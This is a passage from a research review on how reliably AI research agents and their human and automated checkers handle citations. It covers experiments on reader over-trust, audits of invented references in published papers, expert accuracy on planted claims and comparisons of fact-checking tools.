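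Human reviewers also miss studies. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes an automated meta-analysis system whose developers compared the studies it selected with those in a published meta-analysis done by people. Three of the system's eight studies were not in the published version, so its initial precision was 62.5%. After checking the discrepancies, the developers judged seven of the eight relevant, which raised precision to 87.5%. One of the additional studies was a preprint on a site that the human team had not searched. This is a single small comparison by the system's own developers, but it shows that a mismatch can result from an omission in the human review.

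The objection weakens some results much more than others. It hardly affects the library test, because an article either contains the phrase "Spanish plume" or doesn't, and the same agents found far more articles containing it after logging in. It also doesn't affect results about retractions or who owns a clinic's website. It matters more when experts have to judge whether a mention is substantial or a synthesis is insightful, and Al Kalbani and colleagues' two reviewers could not agree on insightfulness.

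The Cochrane comparison falls in between. Some of the disagreements with the reviews must be about emphasis, and in a few the agent may be right. But reversing a treatment's effect or inventing an effect size is an error, and a reader can confirm it from the original studies without trusting the review. A fairer way to measure the remaining disagreements would be to have a second expert team independently answer some of the same questions. If their conclusions matched the published ones only slightly better than GPT-6.1 Sol's did, most of the apparent gap between the model and the reviews would reflect ordinary differences between reviewers.

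## Why readers over-trust fluent answers with references

Readers could catch many of these errors but often don't. In the 2023 audit of search engines, raters could not see the citations and found the worst-sourced answers the most helpful.

Readers over-trust a chatbot when they accept its answers more readily than their accuracy warrants. A reader who accepts nine out of ten answers is slightly too cautious if the chatbot is right 95% of the time, but over-trusts it if it is right 60% of the time. An experiment that only asks people how much they trust an answer therefore can't detect over-trust. Researchers also need to know which answers were right, so they can compare people's confidence with the answers' accuracy and see whether people accept right answers more often than wrong ones. A reader who accepts a sensible number of answers but chooses them poorly can do well on the first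 comparison and badly on the second.

### References as a signal of quality

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether people trust an answer more just because it has references. In March 2024, they recruited 303 people online and let each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own. The answers were up to three sentences long and came with zero, one or five references. A program found these references by searching Google for pages that matched the finished answer. For some participants, it instead used unrelated links from other people's questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

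Average trust was 7.7 without references, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The increase is real but small, about a sixth of the usual spread between ratings, and five references did no better than one. The researchers treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them, so the estimates are less certain than they appear.

Ding and colleagues report that trust rose even when the links were random, though it was 0.27 points lower with random links than with relevant ones. Their figures put trust only about 0.13 points higher with random links than with no references, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between random and relevant links is also puzzling, because participants saw only a number in brackets unless they moved the mouse over it to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with references (9.8%). For the other 90%,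 random and relevant links looked identical, so participants must have been responding to the number in brackets.

Participants who checked a reference rated the answer lower. They chose whether to check, so checking may not have caused the lower ratings. People who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to look at its sources, as the researchers' own theory predicts, since it treats monitoring as a sign of distrust. After participants looked at a random link, their trust in the next few answers did not fall noticeably.

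Most of these results concern trust rather than over-trust, because the researchers did not record whether the answers were right. Random references are an exception. They carry no information about the answer, so any trust they add is unwarranted.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) controlled the accuracy of the answers. They asked 308 people eight questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from "Theta", a fictitious chatbot whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants did not know this. Each reply had an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

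| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% |
| With explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When Theta gave no explanation or sources, people agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the table is best read down each column. An explanation increased agreement whether Theta was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, although the reduction was smaller when the answer also included an explanation.

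This result is compatible with Ding and colleagues' because the two experiments measured different things. Sources also made Kim and colleagues' participants more confident, even when Theta was wrong (5.4 out of 7 for answers with sources and no explanation, compared with 4.9 for answers with neither). People can be more confident in their answers and still be wrong less often. The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. The researchers warn that junk links might have the opposite effect by making a wrong answer look better supported.

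Most participants, 189 of 308, never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, 37% of final answers were right if the participant had opened a source, compared with 24% if they had not. As in the previous experiment, participants chose whether to check, so some of this difference may come from who checked. Even with a relevant source open, participants in these cases still gave the wrong answer almost two-thirds of the time.

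Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In the example about Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million and 430 million, the first about half the second. Participants accepted Theta's answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. This difference is based on only three contradictory explanations, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons. Still, most participants missed or overlooked a contradiction in an explanation of no more than 180 words. A contradiction between two sections of a long research report would be much harder to spot.

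### Length and confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a chatbot's answer was right. GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions of widely varying difficulty, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

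Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy and were poor at recognising which answers were wrong. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants would have given the right one the higher probability about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about errors that the models' written answers did not convey.

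In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. Participants were more confident in an answer that began "I am sure" than in one that began "I am not sure". They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They did slightly worse with long explanations (54%) than with a single sentence that stated only the answer and the model's confidence (57%), though the difference could be due to chance.

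Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may encourage long, confident explanations, because developers train models on people's preferences and people tend to prefer detailed answers. They did not test this. Their experiment also used short answers without references, so it is unclear how strongly length affects readers of a literature review. Shortening OpenScholar's answers barely changed raters' preferences, but that test did not measure how likely raters thought the answers were to be true.

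### Medical answers

An answer can be convincing without references or unusual length. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online health service, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four doctors rated GPT-3's answers, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low. In each of three experiments, about 100 members of the public read ten questions, each with an answer from GPT-3 or a doctor.

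| Author of the answer | Participants who called it valid | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.3 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.1 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.9 |

The table comes from the experiment in which participants did not know who had written the answer. When another group tried to guess, they were right about half the time. All three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words.

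The comparison with doctors is less alarming than it sounds, because the doctors had written quick forum replies, some with typing errors and unexplained abbreviations, and participants found them harder to understand. The difference between the doctors' answers and GPT-3's less accurate ones was also not statistically significant. It is more worrying that participants accepted 87% of the less accurate answers, only eight percentage points fewer than the accurate ones. Some of those judgements were reasonable, because an answer could be classed as less accurate when three of the four doctors had marked it "maybe" and none had called it wrong. Participants were also imagining themselves as patients, and people with the symptoms might read more carefully.

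Shekar and colleagues also found that doctors' judgements depended on whether they knew who had written the answers. Six doctors who did not know the source rated GPT-3's answers about as highly as the human ones, while three who did know rated GPT-3's answers significantly lower. A specialist's rating may therefore reflect knowledge of the source as well as the answer itself, so researchers should hide the source from raters.

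### Reasoning traces

Many recent models generate a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text produced before the answer, and products often display the trace or a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether these traces help people judge the answer. Participants who had finished high school each judged eight answers by DeepSeek R1 to questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for correct judgements.

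The study had five groups of 25 people. The researchers define false trust as the share of a person's accepted answers that were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | 47% |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 44% |
| Explanation in favour | 74% | 58% | 44% |
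| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 41% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with showing the answer alone. False trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. People who saw a trace accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers was four points higher among people who saw an explanation in favour of the answer, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce that difference.

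People's sense that an explanation has helped them is a poor guide to whether it has. In one experiment, when participants rated a model's reasoning trace as helpful, they accepted its answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they rated the trace as unhelpful, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. They also rated the explanation arguing for the answer as the most useful for understanding how the model had reached it, although a different model had written that explanation afterwards. Research agents often display a history of their searches, which might persuade readers in a similar way, but this experiment did not include one.

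### Invented references in published papers

The participants in experiments like these have little at stake. Scientists risk their reputation when they cite a work in a paper, and they can check whether it exists by searching for its title. Even so, many invented references get published.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three collections of preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, and from PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical papers. The difficulty is that a program will fail to find many real works, such as reports in small languages or books with badly formatted titles. The researchers dealt with this in four steps:

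1. A program looks for each reference's title in two large databases, allowing for small differences. It finds 95.1% of them.
2. A language model removes items that aren't academic works and corrects titles that the program extracted badly. This reduces the unmatched share to 1.54%.
3. The program searches Google Scholar for the rest.
4. The researchers compare the share that remains untraceable each month with the share before chatbots became common. They attribute only the excess to AI.

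For example, if 1.0% of references were untraceable in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, the estimate would be that AI invented 0.4% of references in 2025. Ordinary errors largely cancel out, as long as they haven't become more common. The method can't identify which references are invented, but it can estimate their share without doing so.

The share of untraceable references was stable until late 2022 and rose most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly the social sciences and law. The researchers extended the trend to the end of the year and estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025. Almost two-thirds of their monthly total for August came from PubMed Central, where they examined one paper in ten, so the estimate depends heavily on that sample. Papers whose wording suggested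 more use of AI also had more untraceable references, which supports attributing the excess to AI.

Moderation and peer review stopped few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in manuscripts submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not routinely audit reference lists. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had untraceable references, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there. More encouragingly, *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports that Grounded AI, which sells a reference-checking tool, flags about ten times as many problems in manuscripts submitted to publishers as in published work. Both findings can be true because Zhao and colleagues followed only preprints that journals accepted. Journals may reject many manuscripts with invented references and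 still rarely notice such references in the ones they publish.

A letter in the *Lancet* in May 2026 counted invented references in biomedical papers. Its lead author, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, told the journalist 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that the audit covered 2,471,758 open-access papers in PubMed Central. It found about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 in early 2026. Review articles, which doctors' guidelines often draw on, had 57% more invented references than other papers. In one 2025 paper on surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were invented. At the time of the audit, journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

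Naddaf and Quill report in *Nature* that Grounded AI's tool ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked, and *Nature*'s reporters checked the top 100 by hand. They confirmed that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. If the same rate, 65 out of the more than 4,000 ranked, held across all publications from 2025, more than 110,000 would have such a reference.

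These three counts look compatible until they are put on the same scale:

| Count | Papers | Per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | PubMed Central, August 2025 | About 1,400 invented references |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | At least 160 papers with one or more |
| The *Lancet* letter | PubMed Central, early 2026 | 57 invented references |

The first figure assumes 51 references per paper, the average in Zhao and colleagues' sample. It is more than twenty times the *Lancet* figure for the same collection, a gap too large for the difference in dates to explain. The *Lancet* team had to judge each reference. According to 林's interview, it tried to exclude typing errors and shortened titles among more than 97 million references, and its system was 91% accurate. That process could miss many invented references. Zhao and colleagues count every untraceable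 title above the old level, which could include real works whose titles a chatbot had reworded. Someone could resolve much of the disagreement by checking a few hundred of their untraceable references by hand and comparing the verdicts. For now, the evidence for a sharp rise is strong, but the number of invented references is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

Invented references in published papers are only indirect evidence of over-trust. Some come from paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of often worthless papers, and their customers may not care whether the references exist. Topaz says his data cannot be used to separate the effects of AI from those of paper mills and weak review. However, Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers with a few untraceable references among many sound ones, a pattern we would expect if authors accept a chatbot's suggestions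 without looking up each one.

Some of these authors believed they had checked their references. Topaz, who studies AI, began the audit after using a chatbot to polish a commentary. He had verified the references, but the chatbot had added an invented one, and he learned of it from the journal's editor. Naddaf and Quill describe a dental paper that cited a garbled version of a preprint by the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac. Cabanac noticed only because Google Scholar notified him. One of the paper's authors said they had reviewed and verified ChatGPT's suggestions, and that the faulty reference got in by accident during drafting. Checking references at one stage doesn't protect a manuscript if a chatbot can change them later.

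### When relying without checking is reasonable

Nobody can check everything, and distrusting correct answers also leads to mistakes. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants who overrode the model's multiple-choice answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Kim and colleagues' participants rejected between 20% and 33% of the chatbot Theta's right answers. If Theta had been right 95% of the time and people had treated its answers with explanations and sources as they did in the experiment, they would have been right about 77% of the time, compared with 95% for someone who accepted every answer. People would probably trust a more accurate chatbot more, but the example shows how these experiments can exaggerate the harm of over-trust. Palod and colleagues explain that they made half of the answers in their own experiment wrong because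 even people who accept everything rarely go wrong with a nearly perfect model.

Whether to check a source also depends on how long checking takes and how often it corrects a wrong answer. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants who opened a source took about a minute longer on the question. If checking takes a minute and corrects 37% of wrong answers, roughly the rate among those participants, a reader using a chatbot that is right 95% of the time would need about 54 checks, or nearly an hour, to correct one error. With a chatbot that is right 60% of the time, the reader would need about seven. An hour of checking is worthwhile if the error could be in a drug dose, but not if the reader was only curious.

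This argument is sound, but it applies to fewer uses of scientific answers than it might seem to. The audits of research agents found support for well under 95% of cited facts, even allowing for strict judges. Accuracy also varies between questions, and a chatbot's answers are often weakest on obscure or recent subjects, where readers are least able to notice errors. The argument also assumes that checking is slow, which is true of reading a paper to see whether it supports a claim. Confirming that the paper exists usually takes seconds, so saving time is a poor excuse for an invented reference. An author who skips that check may leave others searching much longer for a paper that doesn't exist.

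### Remedies that researchers have tested

The best-supported remedy is to provide real, relevant sources. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, this reduced agreement with wrong answers without reducing agreement with right ones. Providing sources without an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers further, but it also reduced agreement with right ones. Theta was right 50% of the time, and at that accuracy people did slightly better with sources alone than with both sources and an explanation. If Theta had been right more than about 57% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have done better with both.

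Asking a chatbot to reconsider can make people more confident in their answers without changing them. In a preliminary study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people each answered three questions with ChatGPT, then tried again using follow-up requests, such as asking why its answer might be wrong. They kept the same answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

To test wording that reflects a model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording happened to match it, such as "I am not sure" on a question where the model gave its answer a low probability. With these explanations, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet their own final answers were no more accurate, because they had no better answer to replace a doubtful one. Readers who can look things up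 might benefit more, but the study did not test that. Palod and colleagues cite a similar result for older AI systems, in which displaying a confidence score brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy without improving their decisions.

Showing people arguments for and against an answer looked promising in Palod and colleagues' own experiment. People who saw the arguments accepted right answers seven points more often, and wrong answers seven points less often, than people who saw only the answer. With 25 people in each group, the result justifies a larger trial but not a product redesign. The equivalent in a literature review might be a short section on the studies that disagree with its conclusion, and the same method could test whether that helps.

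For published papers, the main remedy is to check references automatically before review. In *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编* (林, 2026), Sabine Kleinert, a deputy editor of the *Lancet*, says that the *Lancet* journals screen submissions for references that no database can verify, and that editors then examine the suspicious ones. The journals will reject a paper over inappropriate invented references even after accepting it. She adds that current tools cannot always detect the most convincing inventions.

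Screening also raises false alarms. Of the 100 publications that Grounded AI's tool ranked as most suspicious, 22 turned out to have genuine references, and the reporters could not reach a conclusion about another 13. GPTZero, another company, screened more than 700,000 references for a 2026 machine learning conference and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 manuscripts, for people to check. A large conference can manage that much checking, but perhaps a small journal with one part-time editor cannot. Publishers have so far reported how much these tools flag, but not whether fewer invented references reach print as a result.

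## How reliable expert and automated checking is

Journals that screen references leave the final decision to a person, and most tests of AI answers treat an expert's verdict as correct. Experts make mistakes too, but comparing their verdicts only with one another can't show how many. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) measured experts' accuracy by hiding claims with known labels among those the experts were checking. Without AI help, the experts labelled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

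### Hidden claims with known answers

The experts were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, each with at least one published first-author paper in the area they checked. Each wrote six research questions, and three research agents (OpenAI's, Google's and an open-source one) produced reports on these questions. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking, one from each agent, and received about 40 claims per report.

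They had to decide whether the scientific literature in general supports a claim, which is harder than comparing the claim with its reference. In this test, a sentence counts as supported only if sources bear out every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part.

The test set has 621 claims from 15 reports, including the 143 hidden claims. Huang and colleagues made 120 of the hidden claims by altering a sentence to make it wrong. One report stated that soils affected by human activity typically contain about one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells, which they changed to one per 300. In another, they swapped the names of two papers, so each was credited with the other's finding. The remaining 23 hidden claims were true and narrow, and a person had checked each against its source.

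The students knew that the set contained hidden tests they had to pass to receive full pay. When the researchers later revealed the hidden claims and how they had made them, the students agreed with 99.3% of the intended labels. Faulty test items are therefore unlikely to explain the low score.

The students judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, a score of 60.8%. Labelling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%, because only 23 of the claims were true. So at least 33 of the students' 56 mistakes must have been planted errors that they accepted. Depending on how they did on the true claims, they accepted between 28% and 47% of the planted errors, which is better than the roughly 50% expected from random guessing but still too many.

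The score is also a poor estimate of their accuracy on an ordinary report, where most claims are true. Suppose they accepted all 23 true claims and caught 64 of the 120 planted errors. At those rates, they would label about 87% of claims correctly in a report where 27% were unsupported. They would still miss almost half of the unsupported claims, which is what matters to someone relying on the check.

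At three reports per student, the 15 test reports imply only five students, and a different five might have scored quite differently. More experienced researchers might also do better, although Huang and colleagues chose students because senior researchers in their trials often paid less attention to fine details. Time was also short. The whole benchmark, including a separate set on computer science, took just over 400 expert-hours for 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim over all rounds of checking. The researchers had found that a single difficult claim could take hours. Even so, the students reported high confidence in their verdicts.

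### From labelling to auditing

Huang and colleagues then changed the experts' task. In their procedure, called audit-then-score, the labels stay open to challenge:

1. An expert labels each claim and gives a reason. These labels form the first version of the benchmark.
2. An AI agent checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with a label, it submits its own verdict with evidence and an explanation.
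3. The expert compares the two arguments and accepts the agent's verdict only if its case is stronger.
4. The researchers update the benchmark with the accepted changes, and only then score the agent against it.

The researchers ran three audit rounds, each with a stronger agent. The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4% after the first round, roughly 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an Amazon article by some of the same researchers, offers an explanation: an expert who starts from nothing has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two cases.

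Huang and colleagues also published a breakdown of who corrected or misled whom. Its totals match the first audit round, and its percentages convert to these counts:

| Expert alone | Agent | Expert after the audit | Hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
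| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

The experts changed their answer in 32 of the 40 cases where the agent was right and they were wrong. They weren't simply deferring to the agent, because they kept their answer in 19 of the 23 cases where they were right and it was wrong. The experts got 87 of the hidden claims right on their own and 115 after the audit, while the agent alone got 104 right.

The last row shows a weakness of the procedure. An audit starts only when the agent disagrees with the benchmark, so nobody rechecks a claim that both get wrong unless a later agent reaches a different verdict.

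The design also can't show how much of the improvement came from the agents' arguments. The experts saw many claims more than once, and a second look might have helped without any agent. A comparison group that rechecked its own labels unaided would have separated the two effects. However, the extra accuracy required fairly little expert time, since the three audit rounds together took about a third of the expert time spent on the test set.

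### Unsupported claims in ordinary reports

Excluding the 120 planted errors, the experts finally labeled 27% of the claims in the test set as unsupported. One report included the claim that 75% of American participants in a 2024 trial called PILLAR preferred an injected HIV-prevention drug to daily pills. The expert who checked this claim found neither the trial nor the figure in the cited press release. The expert also objected that the trial was not due to finish until December 2025, but this is a weaker reason because researchers can publish early results.

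The 27% probably overstates the share of unsupported claims in a whole report. The researchers oversampled claims that were central to a report's argument or that an automated checker had flagged as likely to be wrong. A sentence also fails if any part of it is inconclusive. But the experts still got 13 of the 143 hidden claims wrong at the end, so they may also have missed some errors in the ordinary claims.

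Studies of human authors have found similar-looking error rates, but this doesn't show that the agents were about as reliable, because those studies checked whether a cited source backs a statement, in samples that weren't weighted towards suspicious claims. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* estimated that 25.4% of references in medical papers were wrong or problematic, somewhat more than Baethge and Jergas found later.

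### Automated checkers on the same claims

Most older fact-checking programs split a sentence into single facts, search the web for each, and compare it with short extracts from the results. Huang and colleagues tested four programs of roughly this type: VeriScore, FactCheck-GPT, SAFE and FIRE. They also adapted GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent, to check claims.

Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, works more like a person reviewing the literature. It reads the whole report to work out what the claim means, plans several searches, and summarises the documents it finds. It then uses follow-up questions to search each document for details that the summary may have left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more. Finally, it gives a verdict with reasons.

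| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% | 23% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51% | 39% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | 20% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | 77% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88% | 24% |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 92% | 20% |

The estimates in the last column follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall, which imply that about 61% of the claims were supported. A program that accepted every claim would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, more often than any of the four snippet-based tools.

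VeriScore and SAFE failed mainly by rejecting sound claims. A sentence in a research report often summarises a whole paper or combines several, so no short extract confirms it, and these tools tend to call a claim unsupported when they can't find a match. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found the same tendency in VeriScore on other kinds of text. Where two human annotators agreed on a label, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A high rate of unsupported claims from such a tool may therefore reflect the tool's errors more than the quality of the answers.

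GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepted nearly every sound claim but also most of the unsupported ones, often because it had found a source on the same topic. Searching more deeply raised its cost by more than half without improving its accuracy. DeepFact-Eval rejected about as many unsupported claims as VeriScore did but accepted more than twice as many sound ones.

Checking claims this thoroughly costs about $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, or roughly $165 for a report of 142 statements, the average length of GPT-5's reports in *DeepTRACE*. Checking related claims in groups of ten lowers the cost to about $30 and the accuracy to 76.3%. An expert spending 25 minutes on each claim would need nearly 60 hours.

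### A benchmark revised with its top scorer

DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in the second and third audit rounds, so its arguments helped to revise the labels that it was then scored against. The experts accepted only changes that convinced them, but a persuasive wrong argument would have introduced an error and raised DeepFact-Eval's score. Apart from the agent in the first round, the other tools had no chance to influence the labels. This probably inflates DeepFact-Eval's lead somewhat, but it seems unlikely to account for a 14-point gap over GPT-Researcher. The experts' rise to 90.9% doesn't have this problem, because the researchers had fixed the hidden labels in advance.

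Benchmarks built by other researchers provide a useful check on DeepFact-Eval. It matched 84.6% of the labels in a sample from SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with abstracts, and 82.0% in a sample from Factcheck-Bench, which covers general questions. After reviewing the mismatches, Huang and colleagues estimated its true accuracy at 94.7% and 93.0%, respectively.

Some of the original labels look wrong. For example, the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer is labeled true in SciFact. The abstract behind that label reports no convincing link for common variants, but its results for a rare variant were compatible with a considerably higher risk. Labeling the claim true overgeneralizes a limited finding, much as chatbots do.

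However, the researchers reviewed only the claims on which DeepFact-Eval and the benchmark disagreed. They didn't look for claims that both got wrong, so the review could raise DeepFact-Eval's score but not lower it. The SciFact estimate also rests on few decisions. Of the 29 mismatches, 12 had evidence that didn't justify the label. Experts couldn't settle seven of the other 17, and in the remaining ten they favoured the original label six times and DeepFact-Eval four times. A fairer estimate would require also checking a random sample of the claims on which the two agreed.

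### Agreement without accuracy

Researchers usually defend their labels by reporting how often two annotators agree, but annotators can agree and still be wrong. Two who accepted every plausible claim would agree perfectly, yet both would be right on only 16% of the hidden claims in *DeepFact*. Agreement can also rise because one annotator follows another. When Huang and colleagues tried using several annotators per claim, those even slightly outside their speciality often deferred to the main annotator. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) describes how an ambiguous claim can lead both annotators to the same mistake.

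*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compares how three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same 1,600 summaries of news articles for qualities such as coherence and relevance. Ratings were consistent within each group, with reliability scores of around 0.8 out of 1, but the two groups' average ratings had almost no correlation with each other. An automated judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. The same judge could therefore appear fairly good or useless, depending on which group supplied the ratings.

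Narayanan doesn't establish which group was right. The experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries, as a benchmark requires, while the crowdworkers' ratings varied mainly with the article. But the experts had seen one another's scores before their second round of rating, which may have made them more consistent. High reliability shows that a group would probably give similar ratings again, and the crowdworkers' ratings were also highly reliable.

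The choice of annotator matters for citation checks too. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 and two annotators judged whether sources supported claims. The annotators labelled different samples, and GPT-5.2 agreed with one 82% of the time and with the other 94%. Many disagreements with the first were over borderline claims that the annotator accepted and GPT-5.2 rejected as overstated. GPT-4's 88% agreement with the doctors' majority verdict in SourceCheckup also doesn't show that either was right 88% of the time.

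Adding more automated judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, and their agreement is then weaker evidence than agreement among independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same 1,000 items, and their errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

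When a person and a model disagree, the person isn't always right. Thakur and colleagues had a second person independently judge 537 pairs of sentences and passages on which GPT-4o and the original human rater had disagreed. This person agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original rater about a third of the time. Some of the original raters had missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others accepted a claim that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they knew it from elsewhere. GPT-4o also made mistakes, such as treating "police" and "security specialists" as the same and overlooking the end of a sentence. One additional judge can't settle who was right, but the result is a reason to examine disagreements before counting them as the model's errors.

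### Planted errors in whole papers

Other researchers have tested automated reviewers of scientific papers by planting errors in the papers' methods, statistics or reasoning. The results show what automated checkers tend to miss, but they don't directly measure citation checking.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information that a careful reviewer should have asked for. In one paper, for example, the deleted text included the statement that the authors had reported all their measures. When an AI-generated answer leaves out conflicting studies, the omission may be hard to detect for a similar reason, because nothing in the text is wrong.

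Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and systems that commented more generally caught more errors, so some may have done well partly by flagging almost everything. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both missed mistakes and false alarms for a checker of AI papers. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and people confirmed 83% of the 316 possible mistakes it flagged in published papers. Its warnings are therefore usually worth reading, but a paper without warnings may still contain mistakes.

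These detection rates also depend on how obvious the planted errors are. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), nearly every system caught blatant errors more often than subtle ones. For errors the researchers call general issues, the highest detection rate was 82% in astrophysics papers and 84% in machine learning papers. Two openly available AI reviewers built for machine learning caught less than 3% of all the planted errors in either field.

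### Claims beyond the cited sources

A checker that looks only at the sources an answer cites can't test statements without citations, so even an accurate one misses errors. In a research report, the uncited statements are often the conclusions, because the agent has combined several sources to reach them.

One report in the *DeepFact* benchmark called reinforcement learning the most promising approach to scheduling construction projects when conditions change unpredictably. The claim had no citation, so a citation checker could not have tested it. An expert compared it with recent reviews of the field, found that none established such a ranking, and labelled it inconclusive. A reader choosing between methods might well rely on this claim more than on the properly cited details around it.

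Another report stated that some researchers had proposed training special models to evaluate long texts, and cited a paper that says so. DeepFact-Eval accepted the claim. A human checked the earlier work that the cited paper describes and found that the researchers had used existing language models as judges instead of training special ones. A test of citation support would also have passed the claim, because the mistake was already in the cited paper.

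But checking against the wider literature doesn't replace checking the references. Under Huang and colleagues' definition, a sentence can pass because some other paper supports it, even if the reference attached to it doesn't. A reader who follows that reference wouldn't find the evidence there.

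## How to design a test and read its result

Suppose a small team wants to know how often a research agent makes claims that its cited sources don't support. The team can collect about 50 answers and check about 1,000 claims, most of them with an automated judge. Because people and automated judges both miss errors, the team also has to measure how accurate its checking is.

### Questions and settings

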